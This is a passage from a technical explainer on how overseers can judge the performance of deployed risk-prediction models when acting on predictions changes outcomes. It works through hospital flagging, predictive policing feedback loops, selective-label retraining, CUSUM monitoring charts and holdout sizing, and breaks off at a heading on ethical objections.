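The three hospital systems are easy to tell apart if they publish separate event rates for flagged and unflagged patients. The system in the running example would report 15% for flagged patients and 5% for unflagged patients. The system with perfect sensitivity would report 35% and 0%, and the system that flags at random would report 3.9% and 7.8%.

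With these two rates, the share of patients flagged and the value of e, an overseer can calculate both the base rate and the sensitivity exactly. Suppose a trial shows that treatment prevents half of events. The 15% rate among flagged patients would then have been 30% without treatment, so precision on untreated outcomes is 30%. Flagged patients make up 20% of the total, so they contribute 6 percentage points to the base rate. The other 80% have a 5% event rate and contribute 4 points. The base rate is therefore 10%, and sensitivity is 6/10, or 60%.

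The result also depends less on e. If e could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, sensitivity would be between 56% and 65%, whereas the total alone would give 37% to 91% for the same range of e. Even if the overseer knew only that treatment does no harm, sensitivity would be between 43% and 83%, which rules out random flagging.

The calculation is simple because only one quantity is unknown. Rambachan and colleagues solve a harder version, because they set separate limits for each group of similar cases. Sensitivity is then a ratio with unknowns in both the numerator and the denominator, and they find its highest and lowest values by linear-fractional programming, an optimisation method. An overseer with two published rates cannot set limits by group and has to choose a single range for e that covers every flagged patient.

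In the formula, e is the effect of treatment among flagged patients, which may differ from the average effect in a trial that enrolled everyone. If treatment prevented half of the events among flagged patients and three-quarters of those among the rest, the average effect in such a trial would be 60% (6,000 of 10,000 events prevented). Using that figure, the overseer would estimate precision at 37.5% instead of 30%, and sensitivity at 65% instead of 60%.

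Ordinary practice may also differ from the trial. If a fifth of flagged patients never received the treatment, and they were typical of the group, e would be 0.4 even though the treatment prevents half of events in those who receive it. The way a trial reports its result also matters, because a fall from 10% to 5% can be reported as a reduction of five percentage points or of one half. An overseer who added five points to the recorded 15% would put the untreated rate among flagged patients at 20%, when it is 30%.

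Even with the right value of e, the two rates describe the model at only one threshold. They show how many events fall on each side of it, but not how well the model ranks patients within the flagged and unflagged groups. In the running example, the AUC of the underlying risk scores could be anywhere from 0.51, if the model ranked patients in exactly the wrong order within each group, to 0.94, if it ranked them perfectly.

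This matters if the hospital system wants to change the threshold. Suppose it can treat only the 5,000 patients with the highest predicted risk. Without treatment, about 1,500 of them would have the event if the model cannot distinguish between flagged patients, and all 5,000 would if it ranks them perfectly. The published rates for all 20,000 flagged patients are the same in both cases.

### Providers that steer towards a target

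An overseer with figures for several years might check whether events fall when the hospital system treats more people. This check can fail badly if the hospital system adjusts treatment to keep the event rate steady.

Milton Friedman's *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003) compares US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good one. The Federal Reserve had learned to adjust the money supply to offset changes in output and in velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. It held money growth to 3.2% a year while velocity rose from 1988 to 1997, then let money grow by 7.5% a year as velocity fell. Inflation stayed low throughout, so someone who looked only at money growth and inflation would have seen little connection between them, although Friedman believed that money growth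 drives inflation.

The economist Nick Rowe developed this into a general argument on the blog Worthwhile Canadian Initiative. In his example, which The American Prospect quotes, a passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a driver try to keep a constant speed on a hilly road. The driver presses the accelerator harder uphill and eases off downhill. If the driver does this perfectly, the passenger sees the pedal and the slope change while the speed stays the same, and might conclude that neither affects speed.

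A hospital system could produce the same pattern by treating more patients in hard winters. Here treatment prevents half of the events among flagged patients every year:

| Winter | Events if untreated | Patients flagged | Events prevented | Events published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 8,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Average | 10,000 | 20,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Severe | 12,000 | 40,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |

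An overseer who saw only the numbers of flags and published events would conclude that treating eight times as many patients made no difference. If the hospital system's adjustments fell slightly short, so that it published 6,900 events in the mild winter and 7,100 in the severe one, the treatment would even seem to cause events.

*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that a good control system can leave almost no correlation between a variable and its direct causes. In one simulation, a controller acts to keep a variable at zero while a random disturbance pushes it up and down. The variable is the sum of the controller's output and the disturbance, so both affect it directly. Yet its correlation was 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance, both too small to distinguish from zero. The output and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999, although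 the disturbance affects the output only through the controlled variable.

Many methods for inferring causes from observational data assume that a cause will be correlated with its effect, an assumption called faithfulness. It fails when several influences cancel out exactly. That is normally unlikely, but a control system produces the cancellation by design, and Kennaway points out that collecting more data does not make the correlation reappear. An experiment that changes the treatment independently of need can still reveal the effect.

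How far this applies to a prediction model depends on how the provider uses the model. If sensitivity and the effect of treatment stayed the same every year, the published rate would move with the base rate, from 5.6% in the mild winter to 8.4% in the severe one. A fixed risk threshold gives a result somewhere in between, because more patients cross it and receive treatment in a severe winter, but the extra treatment may not offset the extra risk.

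A steady rate is also weak evidence that the model is good. In an average winter, the hospital system could keep the rate at 7% by treating 60,000 patients at random. Friedman could tell that the Fed was offsetting changes in velocity because he had figures for velocity. The hospital system has no equivalent figures, because no one can observe how many events would occur without treatment. Friedman also found it hard to say whether Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, deserved the credit for better inflation control, because it had improved at about the same time in New Zealand, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Australia.

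### Decisions that affect what gets recorded

So far, the equation has assumed that the hospital system records every event. In practice, staff may be more likely to notice events among flagged patients because they monitor them more closely. If they record all the events among flagged patients but only a share c of those among the rest, the published rate becomes

R = b[s(1 − e) + c(1 − s)].

If c is 80% in the running example, the count falls from 7,000 to 6,200. An overseer who knew b and e but assumed complete records would estimate sensitivity at 76%, because they would mistake the unrecorded events for prevented ones.

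If the hospital system records a small enough share of events among unflagged patients, a better model can raise the published rate. Suppose c is 40%. With a sensitivity of 60%, the system publishes 4,600 events. Raising the sensitivity to 80% prevents 1,000 more events, but the published count rises to 4,800 because more of the remaining events happen to patients whom staff are watching. This happens whenever c is below 1 − e.

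Police patrols are an extreme case, because some crimes enter the records only if an officer is there to discover them. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) study a model with one officer and two regions. Each day, the officer goes to a region chosen at random, with probability proportional to the crimes recorded there so far. The officer discovers a crime with probability equal to that region's true crime rate, and any discovery goes into the records.

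If the two regions have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each receives settles at a random level that depends on the records at the start, and the officer never learns that their rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, all the patrols eventually go to the second region. Each patrol there is slightly more likely to add a record, which makes the next patrol there more likely, and nothing counteracts this. The goal was to send patrols in proportion to crime, which would give the second region 52.4% of them.

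An overseer might not notice anything wrong, because the published success rate improves. If the officer divided patrols evenly, 10.5% of them would discover a crime. When every patrol goes to the second region, 11% do, but in the records crime now appears to happen only there.

Residents' reports of crime don't depend on patrols, so including them reduces the problem. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and both reflect the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the second region 53.6% of patrols, which is close to the right share. This result relies on accurate reporting, but they note considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

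The error is larger when crime rates differ more between regions. The researchers ran simulations with historical crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. In two comparisons, the region with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% and 61.0% of patrols. When the data included only discovered crimes, that region ended up with all the patrols both times. When the data also included reported crimes, its shares still settled too high, at about 60% and 66% according to the formula.

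They propose discarding some of the discovered crimes before updating the model. If 90% of patrols go to one region, the police drop 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other region. This is a form of the reweighting described for loan applicants. The researchers tested it on PredPol, a commercial system that the Los Angeles police and other departments used. In year-long simulations without the correction, PredPol's patrol shares varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the right level. With the correction, the shares fluctuated around the right level.

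An overseer could make a similar correction with published totals if the police disclosed how many patrols each region received. For example, 900 discoveries from 90% of patrols and 100 discoveries from the other 10% imply the same crime rate in both regions. Like other forms of reweighting, this correction fails for a region that receives no patrols. It also assumes that patrols do not deter crime. If they do, discoveries per patrol understate how much crime there would be without patrols, just as recorded precision understates untreated risk in a hospital.

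### Retraining when outcomes are missing

The policing model shows what can happen when a provider updates its predictions using records that its own decisions have filtered. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* studies this problem more generally, for lenders and other providers whose models also change the population. In its lending example, a bank retrains its model each round on the latest data, which include outcomes only for approved applicants.

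A small example proves the result, from the section on missing outcomes, that such a bank can end up arbitrarily far from the stable model it would reach if it saw every outcome. There are two types of applicant, nine in ten are of the first type, and everyone would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from zero to some maximum. At zero, the model gives both types a 50% chance of repaying. Raising θ increases the predicted chance for the second type and lowers it for the first. If the bank could see every outcome, it would choose zero, because any higher value makes the predictions worse for nine in ten applicants.

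However, once θ is above zero, the bank approves only the second type. All of these borrowers repay, so retraining on them pushes θ to its maximum. The error is then as large as the permitted range allows, even though the model does not affect anyone's behavior. The example is artificial, because the model cannot predict that both types will repay. It shows that retraining on approved applicants has no general guarantee, but not how large the error usually is.

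The paper's remedy is to train on a pessimistic estimate of the error for declined applicants. The bank sets a lower and an upper limit on each declined applicant's chance of repaying. For any prediction, the expected error is highest at one of these limits, so the bank can calculate the worst case without knowing the outcome. The method uses a smoothed version of this worst-case error, which is slightly higher but easier to minimise. For approved applicants, it uses the actual outcomes.

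Suppose the bank knows only that a declined applicant has a 60% to 80% chance of repaying. For this applicant alone, a prediction of about 69% minimises the smoothed error. If the bank knew nothing, so the limits were 0 and 100%, the best prediction would be 50%.

The paper then limits how far this method can end up from the stable model. For logistic regression, the difference that the missing outcomes make in one round of retraining is at most

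(M/γ) × (share of applicants declined × average width of their limits),

where M is the largest possible size of an applicant's list of characteristics and γ is the strong convexity from the previous section. Errors can build up over repeated rounds, but only to a certain point. If κ is the largest difference possible in one round, the distance from the stable model eventually stays within κ/(1 − εβ/γ), provided that εβ/γ is below 1. With a ratio of 0.5, for example, the long-run distance is at most about twice κ. The method may never settle on a single model, but it remains within this distance.

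The bank can narrow the limits by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. It chooses a constant L, the most that the chance of repayment can change for each unit of difference between two applicants. Suppose an approved applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, and L allows a declined applicant with a similar file to differ by at most five percentage points. The declined applicant's chance must then be between 65% and 75%. The limits narrow further as successive models approve different kinds of people.

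The researchers tested the method in a simulated lending market based on US credit-score data. The simulation ran for 400 rounds with 100,000 applicants in each, and the bank approved anyone the model gave at least a 50% chance of repaying. After each round, credit scores rose for applicants who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others. These changes were larger for applicants the model had given a higher chance of repaying. The bank also had to limit the gap in predicted scores between Black and white applicants.

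By the end, the average width of the limits for declined applicants had fallen to about 0.08. The method's average error was 0.336, close to that of a bank that saw every outcome. Predicting 50% for everyone would give an error of 0.693. The method's distance from the stable model was 0.212, the smallest of the methods tested. Adding approved applicants from earlier rounds to the training data barely improved on using only the latest ones. A standard reweighting method failed, probably because it requires every applicant to have some chance of approval.

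These results assumed that the bank knew the correct value of L, which was 0.15. The researchers also tried other values:

| Value of L used | Average error | Distance from the stable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.336 | 0.159 |
| 0.1125 | 0.336 | 0.187 |
| 0.15 (correct) | 0.336 | 0.212 |
| 0.1875 | 0.336 | 0.241 |
| 0.225 | 0.336 | 0.282 |
| 0.287 (estimated from data) | 0.337 | 0.363 |

Values that were too low gave better results here because they narrowed the limits. But some applicants' true chances may then lie outside the limits, so the guarantee may fail. The average error hardly changed, so an overseer who saw only that figure could not tell how far the bank's model was from the stable one.

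The main limitation is that the bank cannot learn L from approved applicants alone, just as it could not tell from their records which of the two lines was right in the earlier lending example. It has to rely on expert judgement or approve some applicants at random. The estimate of 0.287 came from 2,000 random approvals. With 200, the estimate was 0.457, about three times the correct value, and even with 10,000 it was 0.207.

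The method is also designed for a provider, which knows the characteristics of every applicant, including those it declined. An overseer with only totals cannot compare declined applicants with similar approved ones, so the limits on a declined applicant's chance of repayment remain 0 and 100%, as in the worst-case bounds.

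## Detecting deterioration over time

An overseer with figures for several periods can look for changes in a model's performance, which is often easier than measuring how good the model is. An error that is the same in every period cancels out when the periods are compared. But detecting a change doesn't identify its cause.

Suppose the sensitivity of the model in the running example falls from 60% to 40%. The published rate then rises from 7% to 8%. With 100,000 patients, the standard error of the rate is about 0.08 percentage points, so an increase of a full point is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, even if the model stayed the same, the rate would also rise to 8% if the base rate rose from 10% to 11.43%, or if treatment prevented only a third of events among flagged patients instead of half.

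### Control charts and the cumulative sum

A control chart plots a figure over time against a limit. When the figure crosses the limit, the chart gives an alarm and someone investigates. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but delays real ones.

Suppose one hospital in the system has 1,000 patients a month and expects 70 events. Chance alone gives the monthly count a standard deviation of about 8. A common rule sets the alarm limit three standard deviations above the expected count, which is about 94 here. If the event rate rises to 8%, the expected count is 80, and only about one month in 20 will exceed the limit. The hospital would wait an average of about 20 months for an alarm.

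The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is faster because it adds up small excesses. Each month, the hospital subtracts 75, which is halfway between 70 and 80, from the number of events. It adds the result to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. The chart gives an alarm when the total exceeds 30. In this example, the event rate rises to 8% after the third month:

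| Month | Events | Events minus 75 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 77 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 71 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 78 | +3 | 3 |
| 5 | 84 | +9 | 12 |
| 6 | 73 | −2 | 10 |
| 7 | 86 | +11 | 21 |
| 8 | 79 | +4 | 25 |
| 9 | 83 | +8 | 33 |

The CUSUM gives an alarm in the ninth month, although no month came close to 94 events. On average, it detects such a change after about seven months. Both charts would give a false alarm only once every few decades.

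Hospitals differ in how sick their patients are, so medical monitoring charts often compare each outcome with the patient's predicted risk. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) mentions these risk-adjusted charts and related tests. Researchers applied the tests retrospectively to deaths at Bristol, where there was a scandal over children's heart surgery, and to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of them. The paper proposes similar methods for tracking how often clinicians disagree with an AI system that grades the work of other clinical AI. It treats an alarm as a reason to review several possible causes, including a change in the mix of cases.

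Risk adjustment causes a problem when the predicted risks come from the model that guides treatment. In the running example, treatment halves events among flagged patients, so the chart would show far fewer events than predicted, and that shortfall could hide a real increase in risk.

### Monitoring untreated patients

One way around this problem is to monitor only patients who received no extra treatment, since acting on the prediction did not change their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that this works for some measures of performance but not others.

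Accuracy and AUC can mislead because they depend on which patients go untreated. That group changes as clinicians learn to trust a model, which seems to have happened with TREWS, the sepsis system described earlier. In the running example, suppose doctors at first treat a random half of the flagged patients and later a random 90%. They never treat unflagged patients, and the model does not change.

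| Among untreated patients | Half of flagged patients treated | 90% of flagged patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 93% |
| Sensitivity | 43% | 13% |
| AUC of the flag | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Event rate if flagged | 30% | 30% |
| Event rate if not flagged | 5% | 5% |

An overseer who tracked accuracy would think the model had improved, while one who tracked AUC would think it had deteriorated. An analyst could try to correct these measures by reweighting, as in the lending example. But Feng and colleagues point out that this requires estimating each patient's chance of treatment, which is hard while clinicians' trust in the model is changing. When some patients are almost certain to receive treatment, the weights can also become extreme and cause false alarms.

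The last two rows of the table do not change, because they give the event rate for patients with the same prediction. For a model that predicts probabilities, the calibration curve is the equivalent. Feng and colleagues prove that an analyst can monitor these rates using untreated patients alone if either of two conditions holds.

One assumption is conditional exchangeability, also called no unmeasured confounding. Among patients with the same prediction and the same values of any other recorded factors the analyst adjusts for, the decision to treat must be unrelated to the outcome they would have had without treatment. This would be true if doctors based the decision on the prediction alone.

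The other condition, time-constant selection bias, allows doctors to use unrecorded information, provided that the resulting bias stays the same over time. Suppose patients with a certain score have a true untreated risk of 30%, but doctors treat those who look sickest, so only 22% of the untreated patients have the event. If the true risk rises to 36% and the gap stays at eight points, the rate among untreated patients rises to 28%. Both observed rates are eight points too low, so the chart still shows the correct six-point increase. If doctors also started to rely more on how patients looked, the gap might grow to 14 points. The rate among untreated patients would then stay at 22%, and the chart would not show the increase.

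Neither condition requires every kind of patient to have some chance of going untreated. The chart can control false alarms even when some kinds of patient are always treated, but it may then miss real changes. For example, if doctors treat every flagged patient, the chart cannot detect a change that affects only flagged patients.

### The score-based CUSUM

Feng and colleagues' chart compares each untreated patient's outcome with the risk that patients with the same prediction had before any change. In the version that uses logistic regression, the chart's value after patient t is

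C(t) = the maximum, over possible starting points t′, of ‖ sum from i = t′ to t of Zᵢ(Yᵢ − pᵢ) ‖.

Here Yᵢ is 1 if patient i has the event and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the earlier risk for patients with the same prediction. Zᵢ is a short list of numbers, such as 1 and the model's prediction, which lets the chart detect both a general rise in risk and a change limited to high or low predictions. The double bars mean that the analyst adds the absolute values of the resulting sums. Statisticians call each term Zᵢ(Yᵢ − pᵢ) a score, which is unrelated to a risk score.

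The terms average zero before a change and tend to accumulate after it. The chart covers every possible starting point because nobody knows when the change happened. If the earlier risks are unknown, the analyst estimates them from an initial group of patients, then updates the estimate for each new patient using only the patients who came before.

This chart needs an alarm limit that varies, because the mix of untreated patients keeps changing. The analyst simulates many sets of outcomes for the actual patients, assuming that nothing has changed. After each patient, the analyst sets the limit so that the share of simulations that have crossed it so far follows a planned schedule. If the schedule reaches 10% by the end of monitoring, for example, the chance of any false alarm over the whole period is 10%.

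### Simulations and a hospital study

In simulations with a target false alarm rate of 10%, false alarms were too frequent when the initial group was small, but the rate approached the target as the group grew. The researchers also simulated models that the provider keeps retraining. On stable data, a simple regression model had a false alarm rate close to the target when changes were measured in percentage points of risk. Gradient-boosted trees, a more complex method, triggered alarms in 19% of runs because retraining did not keep them perfectly calibrated.

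Retraining can also delay or prevent an alarm. After a large simulated change, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients. After a smaller change, fewer than half of the runs produced an alarm, because retraining had often restored calibration before the chart had accumulated enough evidence to trigger one.

In the simulations of clinicians' trust, over-trust substantially delayed the alarm when risks changed mainly among high-risk patients. Doctors in this scenario treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost no one below it, so few high-risk patients remained untreated. Over-trust made little difference when risks changed at both ends of the scale. A hospital that follows its model closely may therefore be slow to find out that the model no longer works for the patients it flags.

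Feng and colleagues then let the selection bias change over time, in a way that partly hid the deterioration. When doctors' behaviour changed at the same moment as the risks, the chart's chance of detecting the deterioration fell by 30%. They consider this timing unlikely, because doctors would have to know exactly when the model began to fail. But an outside event could change both behaviour and risks at once.

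Their hospital study may include such an event. Using records of 2,434 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, they simulated monitoring a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They trained it on data from January 2018 to May 2019 and started monitoring in mid-December 2019. They counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. With the false-alarm probability set at 20%, the chart signaled an alarm in late 2020. Its rise suggested that the change had begun in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

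The researchers list several possible causes: the types of patients having surgery had changed, the virus had affected many people's health, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The change in drug use complicates the result because patients who received one of the drugs counted as untreated. If doctors used that drug differently, the comparison group's outcomes could have changed even if patients' underlying risk had stayed the same.

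They also tested a version of the model that they retrained after every ten patients, using 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. Its AUC recovered from 0.59 to 0.63, and the chart showed no change in calibration. However, monitoring of this version began only in October 2020, after an initial period that included the start of the pandemic. An AUC of 0.63 is also modest, and a chart that tracks only calibration would not detect poor ranking.

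### Choosing what to monitor

In their later paper on hospital readmissions, Feng and colleagues compare three criteria for raising an alarm. Their example is a model that predicts each patient's risk of readmission with and without an early follow-up appointment. Its predictive values are the shares of its high-risk and low-risk predictions that prove correct.

| Criterion | What an alarm suggests | Requirements when doctors choose treatment freely |
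|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Too few predictions are correct overall | No unmeasured confounding, some chance of each treatment for everyone, and an initial study of how doctors choose |
| Predictive values by subgroup | Too few are correct in a chosen subgroup | The same, plus a minimum level for each subgroup |
| Over-confidence | Predicted risks in some subgroup are too extreme | No unmeasured confounding |

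If the hospital assigns treatment at random, it no longer has to assume no unmeasured confounding. For each criterion, the researchers compared random assignment with ordinary practice in 12 simulated scenarios. They also tested a naive chart that does not account for the model's effect on treatment. A sudden change occurred after 500 patients. Each chart had a 10% false-alarm rate over 4,000 patients.

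The naive chart was the fastest when risks changed for everyone but among the slowest in other scenarios. Precision had already fallen once doctors began to act on the model, so some of that speed came from counting the effect of treatment as deterioration. Of the charts that adjusted for treatment, the one based on the over-confidence criterion was consistently the best at detecting a change, especially a small one.

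Random assignment helped only when the change affected outcomes under follow-up. It slowed detection when the change affected patients without follow-up, because ordinary practice already supplied more of those patients. The researchers conclude that the over-confidence criterion with ordinary data is a reasonable choice for this case. Its main drawback is that an alarm is hard to interpret, since it may come from a very small subgroup or from a model that was poorly calibrated from the start.

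### Monitoring before outcomes are known

All of these methods need outcomes, which can take months or years to arrive. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, gives typical delays of 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. While they wait for outcomes, providers often monitor only the inputs and the model's predictions, which is called label-free monitoring.

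*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) explains that a provider without outcomes can detect only changes that involve the inputs. If a new infection doubled the risk of patients whose records looked the same as before, the model would produce the same predictions. Any statistic calculated from the inputs and predictions would then have the same distribution, however large the sample.

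Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an arbitrary model's accuracy on new cases can be identified only if the analyst's assumptions determine exactly how outcomes now depend on inputs. This holds even if the analyst knows everything about the old inputs and outcomes and the complete distribution of the new inputs.

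Suppose the share of patients flagged in the running example rises from 20% to 25%, and let all events be those that would occur without treatment. If flagged and unflagged patients have the same event rates as before, the base rate is now 11.25% and precision is still 30%. If events have instead become more common, while the model flags the same shares of patients with and without the event, the base rate is 21.25% and precision is 51%. The share flagged is the same in both cases, so a method that uses it to estimate the base rate and precision must assume one case, and its estimates will be wrong in the other. Accuracy differs only slightly, at 78.75% and 79.25%.

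Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a method that often works well. The analyst chooses a confidence threshold so that, on old cases, the share of predictions below it equals the model's error rate. The share of new predictions below that threshold is the estimated new error rate. On image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But in the infection example, the method would still estimate the old error rate, because the model's confidence would not have changed.

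Solozobov tested four label-free monitors on 1.37 million Lending Club loans from 2008 to 2018. Changing the recorded outcome of up to 25% of loans affected none of the monitors, because they never use outcomes. In the unaltered data, borrowers changed so much over the decade that all four monitors gave alarms from 2012 onwards, with or without added deterioration. The combined alarm was therefore at its maximum every year and could not show that anything had become worse.

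A monitor that has outcomes can still miss a change. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, studies conformal test martingales, which rank how unusual each new case is compared with earlier ones and accumulate evidence that the ranks are no longer evenly spread. In his simulation, a shift of two standard deviations in both the input and the outcome produced overwhelming evidence of change, but a shift of 20 in the input and 10 in the outcome produced none.

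In Hallberg Szabadváry's example, the monitor missed a harmless change: the inputs shifted, but their relation to outcomes stayed the same, so the predictions remained valid and just as precise. Solozobov equates this with the limitation of label-free monitoring, but it is closer to the opposite. More generally, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) shows that such martingales miss any shift that leaves the distribution of the monitored score unchanged, and some of those shifts could be harmful.

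### Finding the cause of an alarm

In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza (2026) reports that changes with different causes leave different patterns in simulated data, which can help an analyst choose between explanations. But according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), identifying the mechanism behind a change is an open problem, even when the analyst has outcomes from after deployment.

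*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes an order for ruling out explanations when a credit model's KS statistic falls. This statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who default and those who repay. The lender first checks whether chance could explain the fall, then reweights the earlier loans to match the current mix of products, and then to match the current borrowers' characteristics. Wang attributes any remaining fall to the model.

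Wang tested the method only in simulations. Even after reweighting by product and borrower, a fall in the KS statistic can have causes other than a deteriorating model. For example, easier repayment terms could lower the statistic by preventing defaults among risky borrowers.

Ordinary methods for detecting change do not distinguish changes the model caused from changes that would have happened anyway. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) proposes a detector designed to do so, but its tests on three datasets used artificially added effects. An experiment that assigns predictions at random gives more direct evidence that predictions alter outcomes. Such an experiment would need about 60 patients per group if acting on a flag cut the event rate from 30% to 15%, but about 4,000 if it cut the rate only to 28%, according to a formula in *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter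 and Krempl, 2026). Even at these sizes, the experiment would miss the effect about half the time, because the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance.

### Monitoring with only periodic totals

Most of these procedures were built for individual records, but some simpler versions work with totals:

| Procedure | Minimum figures for each period |
|---|---|
| Control chart or CUSUM of the event rate | Cases and events |
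| Chart of the share flagged | Cases and flags |
| Risk-adjusted CUSUM | Cases, events and the sum of predicted risks |
| Calibration among untreated patients | Untreated cases and events in each band of predicted risk |
| Average predictive values under random treatment | Cases and events by flag and treatment, and each flag group's chance of treatment |

An overseer can set a cautious limit for the risk-adjusted chart without knowing individual risks. The overseer can assume that every patient has the same risk, because that is when chance variation in the number of events is greatest for a given sum of predicted risks. Wang's method and charts of a risk score's AUC, by contrast, need individual records or very detailed tables.

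An overseer who charts the published rate also has to allow for ordinary variation in the base rate. If the base rate has a year-to-year standard deviation of half a percentage point, the published rate in the running example has one of about 0.36 points. The increase from 7% to 8% is then less than three standard deviations, although it is more than 12 times the sampling error. Estimating this variation takes many periods, and ten years of annual reports provide only ten figures. Monthly figures would help if the overseer allows for seasonal patterns.

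Separate event rates for flagged and unflagged patients would also help to explain an alarm. Each of the three explanations at the start of this section produces 8,000 events, but they divide the events differently:

| Explanation | Event rate if flagged | Event rate if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 15% | 5% |
| Sensitivity falls to 40% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Base rate rises to 11.43% | 17.1% | 5.7% |
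| Treatment prevents only a third of events | 20% | 5% |

These patterns identify the cause only if one thing changed at a time. Rates of 10% and 7.5% would also result if sensitivity stayed at 60%, the base rate rose to 15% and treatment began to prevent 78% of events among flagged patients. To rule this out, the overseer would need separate evidence about how well the treatment now works.

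## Holdouts and other comparisons that recover performance

To calculate sensitivity, the overseer needs to know what happens to flagged patients who receive no treatment. The overseer can learn this from a holdout, a randomly chosen group of cases for which the provider records the model's predictions but does not act on them.

Suppose the hospital system holds out 5,000 of its 100,000 patients. The model flags about 1,000 of them, but staff do not use the flags to decide whom to treat.

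| | Patients | Events | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout, flagged | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Holdout, not flagged | 4,000 | 200 | 5% |
| Everyone else, flagged | 19,000 | 2,850 | 15% |
| Everyone else, not flagged | 76,000 | 3,800 | 5% |

The holdout gives a precision of 30% (standard error about 1.5 percentage points) and a sensitivity of 300 out of 500, or 60% (standard error about 2.2 points). Comparing the two flagged groups shows that treatment prevents half of events, give or take 2.6 points. Withholding treatment from the holdout therefore led to about 150 events that treatment would have prevented.

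The overseer learns much less if the hospital system publishes only the overall rates, which are 10% in the holdout and 7% elsewhere. The overseer can then use the earlier equation to calculate the base rate and the product of sensitivity and treatment effect, but not sensitivity or treatment effect separately. The patients in the holdout would have suffered the same harm whichever rates the hospital system published.

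The 4,000 unflagged patients in the holdout would not have received treatment anyway. The hospital system could instead hold out 1,000 patients chosen at random from those the model flags, and use all 80,000 unflagged patients to estimate the event rate in that group. This would cut the standard error for sensitivity to about 1.2 percentage points, with no more preventable events than under the full holdout. The full holdout is still useful if staff also act on low scores, for example by sending low-risk patients home sooner.

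Doctors may still treat held-out patients on their own judgement. The holdout then measures the risk under ordinary care, which is the right comparison for judging the deployment. That risk is lower than the risk without treatment. In the first section's example, where doctors were already treating 30,000 patients, the holdout's event rate would be 6.5%, compared with 7% under the model. A holdout of 5,000 would often fail to detect this harm, because the standard error of the difference is almost 0.4 percentage points.

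### How large a holdout should be

Providers can also use a holdout to retrain a model on outcomes that the model has not changed. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, study how large it should be for this purpose. A large holdout deprives many people of the model's benefit, while a small one produces a less accurate model for everyone else. The total cost is

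ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where N is the number of people, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost of holding someone out, and k₂(n) is the average cost for everyone else of using a model trained on only n cases.

Suppose that a perfectly trained model would prevent three events per 100 patients, so k₁ is 0.03, and that training on n cases leads to 7.5/n extra events per patient. For 100,000 patients, the costs are:

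| Holdout | Preventable events in the holdout | Extra events from a less accurate model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 743 | 773 |
| 2,500 | 75 | 293 | 368 |
| 5,000 | 150 | 143 | 293 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 68 | 368 |
| 20,000 | 600 | 30 | 630 |

The best holdout size here is 5,000 patients, or 5% of the population. It grows with the square root of the population, so a system with 400,000 patients should hold out 10,000, or 2.5%.

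Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that there is a single best holdout size under four conditions. The loss from holding someone out must not depend on how many others the provider holds out. More data must make the model more useful, and each extra case must help less than the one before. The model must also be worse than no model when trained on too little data and better when trained on enough. The first condition can fail if doctors learn how the model behaves and apply what they learned to held-out patients. The hardest quantity to estimate is k₂(n), because measuring it directly would mean giving some patients scores from deliberately undertrained models.

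They also compare strategies over time, as the underlying risks drift. If the provider never updates its model, or retrains it on outcomes that the model has changed, the total cost grows at least in proportion to the number of patients, N. If the provider uses holdouts and updates more often in larger populations, the cost can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), so eight times as many patients would mean about four times the cost. The proof assumes that drift is gradual and that prediction error keeps shrinking as the training data grow. If the model is too simple to capture the true pattern, the cost grows in proportion to N even with a holdout.

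The researchers argue that no method without a holdout can generally compete, because outcomes under the model do not identify what would have happened without it. This claim is too strong when, as in the running example, treatment follows the flag exactly and a trial could estimate the treatment's effect. It is more convincing when doctors consider the score alongside many other factors and nobody records how much it influenced them.

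### The ethical objection

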